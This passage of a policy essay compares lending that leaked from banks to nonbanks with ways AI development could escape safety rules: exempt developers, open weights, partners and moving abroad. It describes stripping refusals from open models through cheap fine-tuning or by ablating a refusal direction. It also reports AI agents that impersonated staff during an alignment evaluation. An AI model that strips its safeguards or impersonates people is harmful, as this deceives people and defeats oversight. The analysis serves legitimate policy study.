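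Mortgage lending can also move to nonbanks more easily than most other lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy standard mortgages and guarantee them. A nonbank can make a loan, sell it to one of them within weeks and use the money to lend again, so it needs little long-term funding of its own. The risk of default passes to the two companies and, behind them, to taxpayers. Fintech lenders depend almost entirely on this support, according to Chicago Booth.

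Banks can sell mortgages in the same way, which weakens the effect of a capital rule. A bank facing a higher requirement can still make the loan, sell it and keep its customer. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues accounted for this in a later paper, first called *The Limits of Shadow Banks*. They found that changes in the market for selling mortgages, such as central bank purchases, affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did.

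### When supervisors discouraged risky loans

Rules other than capital requirements can also push lending out of banks. In 2013 US regulators issued guidance on "leveraged" loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. In it, they warned banks about lending to companies whose debt would exceed six times their yearly earnings. The guidance set no formal limit, and at first banks largely kept lending as before. In late 2014 the regulators clarified what they expected by publishing answers to banks' questions.

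*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after this clarification. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks. The nonbanks did not appear to lend on laxer terms than banks, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans. If so, banks were indirectly funding the kind of risky loans they had stopped making themselves.

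Irani and colleagues cite similar shifts in consumer lending. In Germany, stricter capital requirements after 2010 moved some loans from banks to peer-to-peer lenders, which match borrowers with individual investors. In the United States, a law that restricted how credit card companies managed risk led some people to borrow from finance companies instead.

### How large the nonbank sector is

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, counts nonbank assets every year. Its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) puts them at $256.8tn at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. Banks held $191.3tn, or 38%, and central banks and public institutions held the rest.

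The $256.8tn is a poor measure of leakage. About a third of it belongs to insurers and pension funds, which mostly invest premiums and retirement savings and would exist even without bank capital rules. Much of the rest belongs to investment funds, some of which own only company shares and so have not taken over any lending from banks.

Nonbank assets grew by 9.4% in 2024, twice as fast as bank assets, but much of this growth came from rising prices. Equity funds grew by 22.4%, and more than 85% of that came from higher share prices. Bond funds grew by 13%, but mostly because investors put in new money. Over the previous five years, bank assets grew slightly faster than nonbank assets, at 6.3% a year against 5.9%.

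The FSB also publishes a narrower figure of $76.3tn, which covers nonbanks whose credit activities could create risks like those of a bank:

| Activity | Typical firms | Assets, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funds that could suffer a run | Money market funds, bond funds | $58.1tn |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance companies | $6.1tn |
| Securitisation | Vehicles that hold pools of loans | $5.3tn |
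| Market dealing that depends on short-term funding | Broker-dealers | $4.9tn |
| Credit insurance and guarantees | Specialist insurers | $0.1tn |
| Unallocated | Other financial firms | $1.7tn |

Even this narrower figure is much larger than the amount of lending that has moved out of banks. Three quarters of it is in funds that investors can withdraw from quickly, and many of those funds hold government bonds or large companies' bonds. The FSB also ignores existing safeguards when it decides which firms to include, so it warns that the figure may overstate the danger. The finance companies in the second row are the most like banks, and they account for 8% of the narrower figure.

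No global total can measure leakage, because measuring it requires an estimate of what nonbanks would have lent without the rule. The studies of company loans and mortgages attempt such an estimate, but only for single markets in one country.

### Private credit and the missing capital advantage

The FSB's narrower measure, $76.3tn, excludes most private credit, the lending that now worries regulators. In private credit, a fund or another nonbank negotiates a loan directly with a company, often one that a private equity firm has bought with borrowed money. Most private credit funds fall outside the measure because they do not rely on short-term funding.

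Nobody knows exactly how much private credit there is. Regulators who tried to count it for the FSB found about $0.5tn, while commercial data suggest $1.5tn to $2tn. Official statistics had no standard definition of private credit, and regulators often can't tell whether a nonbank made a loan itself or bought it from a bank. FinRegRag's blog post *Evolving Private Credit* cites official estimates of $2tn to $2.5tn for private credit funds alone. Even the highest of these estimates is about 1% of all nonbank assets.

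*Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024) found that business development companies had a median capital ratio of 36% under the standard bank risk weights, several times what a bank needs. This contradicts the common explanation that private credit has grown because its funds can operate with less capital than banks. Business development companies are American funds that lend mainly to medium-sized firms and publish their accounts every quarter. At the end of 2024 there were 164 of them with $441bn of assets, about a fifth of the industry.

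US law partly explains the high ratio. A business development company generally cannot take on new debt unless its assets are worth at least 150% of what it owes. A fund with $100m of loans can therefore borrow at most about $67m, and its investors must provide the other $33m. Banks that lend to these funds are at least as strict and typically advance 65% of the value of a sound loan.

The researchers also put the funds through a version of the Federal Reserve's stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession. On average, the funds lost 16.6% of assets on loans and earned 8.3% in income, for a net loss of 8.3%. Their capital ratio afterwards averaged 30.4%, compared with 9.9% for large banks in the 2024 test.

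Other private credit funds publish much less. Chernenko and colleagues argue that these funds hold similar loans and borrow on similar terms, and in one survey their managers reported similar levels of debt. But a fund's accounts do not show whether its investors borrowed the money they put in, or how much debt its corporate borrowers have. The FSB lists such layers of debt among the weaknesses of private credit.

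### Why a bank might rather lend to a fund

Risk weights help explain why companies borrow from funds even when a bank can borrow more cheaply, needs less capital and should be able to offer them a better deal. A loan to a medium-sized company has a 100% weight, while a loan to a fund can qualify for a 20% weight if it is made through a separate vehicle that holds plenty of extra collateral. On $100m, the bank needs $8m of capital for the first loan and $1.6m for the second.

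The company loan earns about 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, while the loan to the fund earns about 2.65 points. But the fund loan ties up far less capital, so before losses and running costs it brings in $1.66 a year for each dollar of capital, compared with $0.81 for the company loan. Losses should also be lower on the fund loan because of the extra collateral, and one large loan costs less to manage than dozens of small ones.

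Banks also run their own private credit funds and earn fees from them. Chernenko and colleagues give two main reasons why this can be more profitable than keeping the loans on the balance sheet. A bank pays corporate tax on its profits, while most of these funds pass their income to investors without paying tax first. Managing risky loans under several supervisors is also expensive for a bank.

The researchers estimated how large that expense would have to be. If a fund's money costs 0.5 to 1 percentage points more than a bank's, the fund needs running costs 0.03 to 0.43 points lower than the bank's to have the advantage. That is plausible, since a fund's running costs are about 1.4% of its loans. If its money costs 1.55 points more, the bank's running costs would have to be at least 63% higher than the fund's. They doubt that tax and running costs alone could explain the choice in that case,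 and suggest that the guidance on leveraged loans may also have kept banks away.

These results rule out the simple explanation that thinly capitalised funds undercut banks, but lending may still have leaked. Lending leaks when a rule pushes it out of a bank, even if the new lender has more capital than the old one. Risk weights, supervision and the guidance are all bank rules that make direct loans less attractive to banks. *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* cites work by Davydiuk, Marchuk and Rosen, who found that business development companies replaced some bank lending, partly because bank regulation had become stricter. American regulators are now trying to reverse the shift. PYMNTS's *Private Credit Sector Could Benefit From New Bank Capital Rules* describes plans, reported in March 2026, for capital rules that would encourage banks to lend more.

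A company that once got both a term loan and a credit line from its bank may now get the term loan, which is riskier, from a private credit fund and only the credit line from the bank. The fund industry denies that private credit has replaced bank lending at all. MFA, which lobbies for investment funds, promotes a September 2025 study by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group. According to MFA's summary, companies that borrow from private credit funds are more likely to borrow from banks too. One would also expect this if term loans had moved to funds while credit lines stayed at banks.

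### How the risk comes back to banks

Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman (2024) argue in *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?* that the businesses of banks and nonbanks are so interwoven that the risks are better described as having "transformed", at least partly in response to regulation, than as having simply moved from banks to nonbanks. A bank that stops lending to companies and instead lends to their new lenders still depends on whether the companies repay.

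How much it depends on them varies with the terms. Here is the money available to absorb losses on $100m of company loans, first if a bank holds them and then if a fund holds them with $65m borrowed from a bank:

| Who holds the loans | Bank capital required at 8% | Fund investors' money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $8m | None | $8m |
| Fund with a $65m bank loan | About $1m | $35m | About $36m |

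In the second case, the bank loses nothing until the loans have lost more than a third of their value. The sponsor of a conduit in 2007 also held very little capital, but it bore nearly all of the losses. Today's private credit arrangement is therefore safer for the bank, if the collateral is worth what the fund reports.

Banks also give nonbanks credit lines to draw on in an emergency, as they did for conduits. In a panic, many nonbanks may draw on these lines on the same day, and banks must find the money when cash is hardest to get. Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman find from regulatory data that banks are exposed to this danger as well as to ordinary credit losses. They also find that the share prices of banks and nonbanks tend to move together, even after accounting for wider market movements.

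Banks also get funding from nonbanks. The FSB notes that nonbanks keep deposits at banks, and that investment funds, insurers and pension funds buy bonds and other securities that banks issue. If nonbanks suddenly need cash, banks can lose part of this funding.

AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds and private credit funds, replied to this research, calling the concerns about private credit "misplaced". AIMA's members have an interest in avoiding regulation, but the figures on fund capital give the reply some support. Shares that fall together are weak evidence of contagion, since a recession would hurt both kinds of firm even if neither had lent to the other. The loans and credit lines in the regulatory data are stronger evidence, because they are direct claims of one firm on the other.

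### The strains of 2025 and 2026

Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 drew attention to these links. Tricolor, a nonbank lender that depended on banks for funding, sold used cars to people with poor credit and financed the purchases. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost $170m on it. Extra collateral protects a bank only if the collateral exists and nobody else has a claim on it, and prosecutors later accused Tricolor's executives of pledging the same car loans to more than one lender.

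The other company was First Brands, a maker of car parts with more than $10bn of liabilities. It had borrowed through syndicated loans and from investors who advanced money against its unpaid invoices. Neither case involved a typical private credit loan, and the losses were small compared with the capital of the largest banks. The cases alarmed investors mainly because several lenders had failed to see how much the companies owed.

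Some private credit funds then had trouble repaying investors who wanted to leave. In November 2025 the asset manager Blue Owl called off a plan to merge one of its funds into a larger, publicly traded one. The larger fund's shares were priced about 20% below the reported value of its loans, so investors in the smaller fund could have taken a similar paper loss. In February 2026 Blue Owl ended regular withdrawals from the smaller fund and said it would return money as it sold loans. It also sold $1.4bn of loans from three of its funds at close to face value. The price suggests that the loans it sold were sound and that the immediate problem was how quickly investors could get their money back.

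Regulators were still concerned late in the year. In October, the FSB included private credit among the main risks it raised with the G20's finance ministers, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). In November, the European Central Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that rising debt and demands for withdrawals could expose investment funds that lack ready cash. That warning covers investment funds in general, including many that make no private loans.

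### Whether long-term investors are safer lenders

Some of this lending is arguably better done outside banks. A run can ruin even a sound bank, which is why governments insure deposits. If a pension fund's loans lose 10%, its members are poorer, but they can't all demand their money the next morning. The bank, meanwhile, can use its deposits for safer loans. Chernenko and colleagues similarly argue that a firm that issues safe claims, such as deposits, does better to back them with safe assets.

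In 2008, insurers and pension funds were buying loans while funds with less patient investors were selling, which fits this argument. Most private credit funds resemble the insurers and pension funds. Many are closed-end, meaning that investors can't withdraw their money for a fixed number of years.

But private credit funds increasingly raise money from investors who expect to be able to leave. Perpetual business development companies usually offer to buy back up to 5% of their shares every quarter. The limit prevents a sudden run, and the fund's board can suspend withdrawals altogether. If investors holding 20% of a fund ask to leave at once, the fund pays out one-fourth of what they asked for and delays the rest. It avoids a forced sale of its loans, but investors in other funds who fear the same delay may ask for their money early.

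A well-capitalised fund can also stop lending long before it fails. Suppose a fund has $100m of loans and $60m of debt, so its assets are worth 167% of its debt, above the legal minimum of 150%. If the loans fall in value to $88m, the ratio drops to 147%, and the fund cannot take on new debt. To get back to 150%, it could sell $4m of loans and use the money to repay debt. In an earlier version of their study, Chernenko and colleagues estimated that cautious funds might shrink by up to 10% within two quarters of a severe recession. The funds' creditors would be safe, but companies that needed to renew their loans would have to look elsewhere, when banks might also be cutting back.

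The 2008 figures also make the behavior of insurers and pension funds in the next crisis look more certain than it is. At the end of 2006 they provided only 0.6% of the money in the average loan that Irani and colleagues studied. With such small holdings, they could easily buy more when prices fell, but this may be harder for investors who already hold a large share of the market.

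## How AI work could move to developers and operators outside the rules

A company that a bank turns down can often borrow from a private credit fund within weeks, because the fund already has the money. AI work can't move that fast unless a covered developer has already published its model's weights. Otherwise, if a safety rule makes covered developers delay a dangerous capability, customers have to wait for an exempt developer to build an equally capable model, which could take years if training stays expensive.

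But once an exempt developer has the capability, it can expand more easily than a lender. A finance company must raise another $100m to lend another $100m, while a developer can offer the same model to ten times as many users by renting more chips.

AI is also getting cheaper with or without a rule, so some of this spread would happen anyway and isn't leakage.

### Exempt developers with plenty of money

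In California and New York, a developer that has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations but revenue of $500m or less has only the lighter duties. Revenue is a weak limit on what a developer can build, because a start-up spends its investors' money before it has many customers. A start-up that raises $3bn could train a frontier model at today's costs.

California counts the previous year's revenue, so a start-up that earns $100m in 2026 and $2bn in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

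Anthropic's proposal would cover this start-up once it spent more than $1bn a year on research and development, but a serious competitor could still stay below that limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433m in 2023, less than half the proposed limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### How soon costs could fall far enough

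A developer with less money has to wait for prices to fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

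Suppose that today's best model cost $1bn to train and an exempt developer can spend $100m on one training run. The cost then has to fall tenfold. If it falls 13-fold a year:

waiting time = ln(10) ÷ ln(13) = 0.9 years, or about 11 months

This assumes that training costs fall as fast as the price of running a model, which is doubtful. Roodman and Bye measured only the running price. OpenAI built both models in their example. A rich company can spend heavily on training to make a model cheap to run, so the low price doesn't show that a small company could have built GPT-5.6 Luna.

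The calculation also assumes that the small developer can get the chips and learn methods that its rivals keep secret, that benchmark scores track dangerous abilities, and that the trend continues. Slower estimates of the fall in cost give much longer waits:

| Yearly fall in cost | What the estimate measures | Wait for a tenfold fall | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Price of a given score, on average | 11 months | 22 months |
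| 4.7-fold | The same, two years after a model first reaches the score | 18 months | 36 months |
| 3-fold | Contribution of better algorithms | 25 months | 50 months |
| 2.1-fold | Price of AI services, adjusted for quality | 38 months | 76 months |

The second row also comes from Roodman and Bye, who found that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and then more slowly. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. A price cut that only removes this premium does not make models cheaper to train.

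The third row comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about threefold. The threefold figure is probably the best guide of the four, because a small developer could use better algorithms too. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about two years, or less if chips also get cheaper.

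*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the source for the last row and uses about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the headline 0.73.

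A developer might also reach today's frontier without crossing the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods get three times as much from each operation, though both numbers are guesses. If so, a developer using those methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, right at the limit in California and New York.

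By the time a small developer catches up with today's frontier, the large developers will have moved on. The small developer may therefore win few customers who want the best model, and the rule may do little to distort competition. Its model could still be dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon keeps that ability when a better one comes out, although defences may have improved by then.

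### Open-weight models and the people who modify them

The developer of an open-weight model can meet every duty in the rule and still lose control of the model. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use, fix a flaw or withdraw it.

Safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, a user can train it again on examples in which it complies. The user may not even need to retrain it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they removed that direction, the models largely stopped refusing.

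The large developers' time advantage shrinks too. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The gap may be wider on real work than on the benchmarks and user ratings behind that estimate. Still, someone with one of these models needs no training budget, so the waiting times in the table don't apply to them.

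Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a model in the Act's upper tier.

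Take the earlier example of a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, which took 6 × 10^25 operations. A modifier would become a provider after using more than 2 × 10^25. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens of examples, which might well be enough to remove its refusals, would take:

6 × 500 billion × 10 million = 3 × 10^19 operations

That is less than 1/600,000 of the amount needed to trigger the test. Arditi's method would use even less. The guidelines therefore cover a company that substantially rebuilds a model, but not someone who removes its safeguards.

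Lowering the compute limit wouldn't solve the problem. A company that teaches a model to answer questions about its products in Danish may use more compute than a person who removes a model's refusals. A limit low enough to catch that person would also cover a huge number of harmless businesses.

California's law counts fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but it is unclear whether someone who lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model has "trained" one. Even if that counts as training, most who do it would have far less than $500m in revenue and so would face only the lighter duties.

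The model's original developer is much easier to regulate, but only before it publishes the weights. A rule could require the developer to test what the model can do once its refusals have been removed. The drawback would be fewer open releases, which small companies use to compete and outside researchers use to study how models work.

### Contractors, spin-offs and partners

A covered developer could also divide its work so that no single company has the full set of duties. For example, a large company could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and license it to a small partner, which improves it with another 4 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26.

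On a plain reading of California's law, the partner is now a frontier developer, but too small for the full duties. The large company has those duties only if it has trained another model above the threshold. In the EU, the large company's model is already in the upper tier, and the partner has used half the original compute, which is over the one-third limit. Both would be regulated providers if they offered their models there.

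A subsidiary would be less useful for avoiding the rule, because California adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. A spin-off might work if the parent gave up control but kept a minority stake and an exclusive right to use the results. The parent would then resemble a bank that kept a conduit's risk without owning the conduit.

These arrangements are hypothetical, not documented cases of avoidance. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise say only that developers might keep models just below a compute threshold.

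Large developers have little reason to move work outside the rules under today's laws. A company that spends $10bn a quarter on compute is unlikely to break itself up to avoid publishing a safety framework, especially as it would have to trust another company with its most valuable secrets. A rule that delayed every release by two months would give developers a much stronger reason to do so.

Outside partners can add to the risk even when nobody is avoiding a rule. Epoch AI reported that AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data. Anthropic would require outside evaluators, and anyone else with privileged access to a covered model, to have security that matches their access. That requirement would cover a contractor who handles a developer's model,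 but not a spin-off that trains its own.

### The case for exempting small developers

Much of the cost of complying is the same for a company of any size. If the full duties cost $10m a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10bn and 10% for one with $100m. Large banks gained a similar advantage from Basel II because they could afford to build their own risk models. A safety rule that drove out small developers would leave customers with fewer choices and the largest companies with more power.

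Regulators also have limited time and expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies building frontier systems in 2025. They argue that regulating more companies would distract officials from the most serious risks and could discourage ordinary businesses from developing and using AI.

A size limit gives companies a reason to stay small. If the full duties cost $10m a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $50m of extra revenue to offset the cost of crossing the $500m line. A slow-growing company might hold back. But a company that doubles its revenue every year would add that $50m in about seven weeks, so few successful AI developers would stop growing for this reason.

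Exemptions for small companies are harder to justify in AI than in banking in one respect. A small bank's failure usually does limited damage because the bank has few loans and depositors, but a small developer's model could do as much harm as a large developer's if it had the same abilities and reached someone who would misuse them. The exemption is therefore safest while small companies cannot afford to build models with dangerous abilities, and the falling cost of AI steadily weakens that protection.

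### How many models will cross the thresholds

In 2025 the more common worry about fixed compute thresholds was that they would soon cover too many models. Two groups made forecasts:

- Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best at some task. It gave a middle forecast and two extreme scenarios.
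- Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute that developers would spend on training and how they would divide it among models. Their low and high figures mark a 90% range.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
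| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |

Epoch AI's middle forecast was about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but its list had only three in May of that year, according to CSIS. Some of the shortfall may come from developers who don't disclose their compute. But Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26, which suggests that much of the shortfall is real. California's threshold currently seems more likely to miss leading models than to cover ordinary ones.

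Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make a regulator's workload easier to plan.

However, a moving threshold would exempt today's most powerful models fairly quickly. Epoch AI's middle forecast assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the threshold after about 18 months. Exempting such models makes sense if the aim is to study the newest risks, but not if today's models already have dangerous abilities.

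### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rule to companies based on their annual spending on AI research or compute, whatever the size of any one model. Their main target is SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics said that cheaper computing would push a growing number of ordinary models above it, so legislators added a second condition, that the compute cost at least $100m.

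In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A rule based on a company's spending would have covered OpenAI and therefore both models.

Their paper also shows how hard it is to define training compute. Legislators would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and whether everyday use counts as training when a model keeps learning after release. They would also have to decide whether the rule still applies if a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then builds a new model from it with less compute than the threshold. Each state could decide differently, so the same model might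 be covered in one and exempt in another.

A company's yearly spending is easier to define, though accountants could still disagree about what counts as AI research. A rule that covers the whole company can also address risks that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of training methods or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already regulates financial firms and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

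Bank capital rules cover firms with a bank licence, and some lending moved to firms without one. AI rules that applied only above a spending threshold would similarly miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes easier as training costs fall.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main purpose is to help the public and government learn about new risks. Their proposal suits that purpose because new risks are likely to appear first at the companies that spend the most. It does much less to contain a dangerous ability that has become cheap. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. It also wants governments to prepare for biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", which would help against models that no developer rule covers.

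## How lending and AI development cross borders to escape a rule

A firm can also be outside a rule because it is foreign. Researchers can measure this kind of leakage well in banking, because for years only some of the banks lending in Britain had to meet British capital requirements.

### Branches and subsidiaries

A foreign bank can lend in Britain through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate British company with its own capital, so British capital requirements apply to it as they do to a British-owned bank. A branch is legally part of the foreign bank and has no capital of its own for the British regulator to measure. The supervisor in the bank's home country sets one requirement for the whole bank, including its branches. This arrangement stops two supervisors from demanding capital for the same loan, but it also means that the British regulator can raise requirements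 for only some of the lenders in London.

Suppose Britain requires capital equal to 11% of a loan and Germany requires 8%. A British bank or a German bank's British subsidiary needs £11m of capital to lend £100m to a company, while the German bank's London branch needs £8m. If shareholders want 15% a year and lenders 5%, as in the earlier comparison of funding costs, the branch can fund the loan for 0.3 percentage points less.

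### How much lending moved to foreign branches

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this difference to estimate how much lending leaked. Between 1998 and 2007 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it supervised. The minimums ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%, while most other countries required a uniform 8%. The researchers had confidential data on 132 changes in these minimums. They studied 104 regulated banks (48 British-owned and 56 foreign subsidiaries) and 173 foreign branches.

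The comparison would mislead if the regulator had raised requirements mainly at banks whose loans were going bad, since those banks would have lent less anyway. Weak supervision helped avoid this problem, because the regulator's reviews concentrated on how a bank organised itself and reported its figures. An inquiry into the 2007 failure of the bank Northern Rock found that supervisors did not have to include a detailed financial analysis in their reviews. Changes in a bank's requirement had almost no connection with recent changes in its loan losses.

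When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. A bank that would have expanded its lending by 10% expanded it by roughly 2% to 4%. Studies of whole economies find a smaller effect. One possible reason is that a requirement aimed at a single bank puts it at a disadvantage against all its rivals, while a general increase does not.

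To see whether branches filled the gap, the researchers divided company lending into 14 industries. If the regulator had raised requirements at the banks that lent most to hotels, for example, did branches that specialised in hotels start to grow faster? Generally they did. For each percentage point of growth that regulated banks lost because of higher requirements, the branches' growth rose by about 3 points. The branches were much smaller, with average lending of £630m against £9.5bn at a regulated bank, but there were more of them:

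share of lost lending replaced = 3.0 × (£0.63bn ÷ £9.5bn) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 33%

For every £100m in lending that regulated banks cut, foreign branches therefore lent about £33m more. Six versions of the test imply a leak of 30% to 36%. The true uncertainty is wider, because each version has its own margin of error and the formula treats all banks as average.

The total leak was probably larger than a third, because the estimate leaves out loans made directly from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds. It also covers only lending to companies outside finance, so it can't show what happened to mortgages.

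Some of the lending may have moved within the same banking group. In early results from a follow-up study, Aiyar and colleagues found that foreign groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain shifted loans to the branch when the subsidiary's capital requirement rose. This effect was stronger than the shift between unrelated banks. A group that moves a loan this way keeps the same customer and the same risk, and changes only the capital requirement.

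Regulated banks, by contrast, did not noticeably expand their lending when the regulator tightened requirements on one of them. The researchers think the branches responded because their lower requirements gave them an advantage. But the branches left most of the gap unfilled, partly because a lender needs to know its borrowers. A large multinational can show its accounts to any bank, while a family firm may depend on a local manager who has known it for years.

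### Money and risk sent abroad

A strict rule at home can also lead a bank to send its own money abroad. Houston, Lin and Ma (2011), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found strong evidence that banks had moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. In the period they studied, the claims of banks from 26 countries on borrowers in 120 others grew from $1.3tn in 1990 to close to $34tn in 2007, according to slides by Houston and colleagues.

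These flows are weaker evidence of an escape from capital rules than the British figures, because a French bank's loan from Paris to a company in a lightly regulated country still counts towards its French requirement. The bank may be avoiding other rules, such as limits on what business it can do. Banks also considered more than how light the regulation was, since they gain little from light regulation if they can't get their money back. Houston and colleagues found that the link was significantly stronger when the receiving country was a developed one that protected property and creditors well.

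The loans banks make abroad may also be riskier. *When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell) examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks had lower lending standards abroad when their home countries restricted their activities more tightly or made it easier for new competitors to enter. Higher capital requirements at home were also associated with lower standards abroad, but more weakly. The pattern was strongest among banks with less efficient supervisors at home. A strict home rule may therefore make loans in the home country safer while its banks take more risk in neighbouring markets. *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?* (Popov, 2012) describes this as risk spilling over through large multinational banks.

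In an article based on a study of international bank takeovers, the finance professor Andrew Karolyi concludes that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern. For instance, a strictly supervised bank may bring better controls when it buys a bank in a loosely supervised country.

### Three ways AI could cross a border

AI work could cross a border because a developer relocates, because users adopt a foreign model, or because a developer withholds a product from a strict market. The evidence for each is very different:

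| Movement | Banking equivalent | Does it happen? | Do AI safety rules cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer relocates | A bank moves its headquarters | Rarely | No known case at a leading developer |
| Users adopt a foreign model | A borrower turns to a foreign branch | Yes, including at large American companies | Nobody has shown it |
| A developer withholds a product | A foreign bank closes its local branch | Yes, often as a delay | Hard to tell; the best-known cases involve privacy and competition law |

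There is no AI study like the British one, and it would have been hard to do one so far. Aiyar and colleagues could compare 132 changes in a binding requirement, but in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn them into law.

### Moving the developer

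AI developers have more often talked about leaving a jurisdiction than actually left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Because OpenAI's main laboratory was in San Francisco, leaving would have meant withdrawing a service from Europe rather than moving the company.

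Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas because of a shortage of electricity, and it wanted the government to help supply more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this warning as an example of how companies use international rivalry in domestic policy debates.

AI companies sometimes move to another country. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on sales of advanced chips, not to a safety rule.

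A developer would gain little by moving to escape a law that applies based on where its product is sold. A large frontier developer that moved its offices to New Jersey or London but kept its New York customers would still have to register in New York.

A rule on training or internal use would be easier to escape by moving. A developer could train a model in a data centre abroad, use it there for research and never offer it to customers at home. Avoiding today's disclosure laws is hardly worth that trouble, but avoiding a binding limit on how capable a model could become might be. The developer would still need a country with enough chips and electricity, and researchers willing to work there.

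### Kimi K3 and American companies

Users can switch to a foreign model without they or the developer having to relocate. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration considered action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese developers that it suspected of copying American models through distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not sign.

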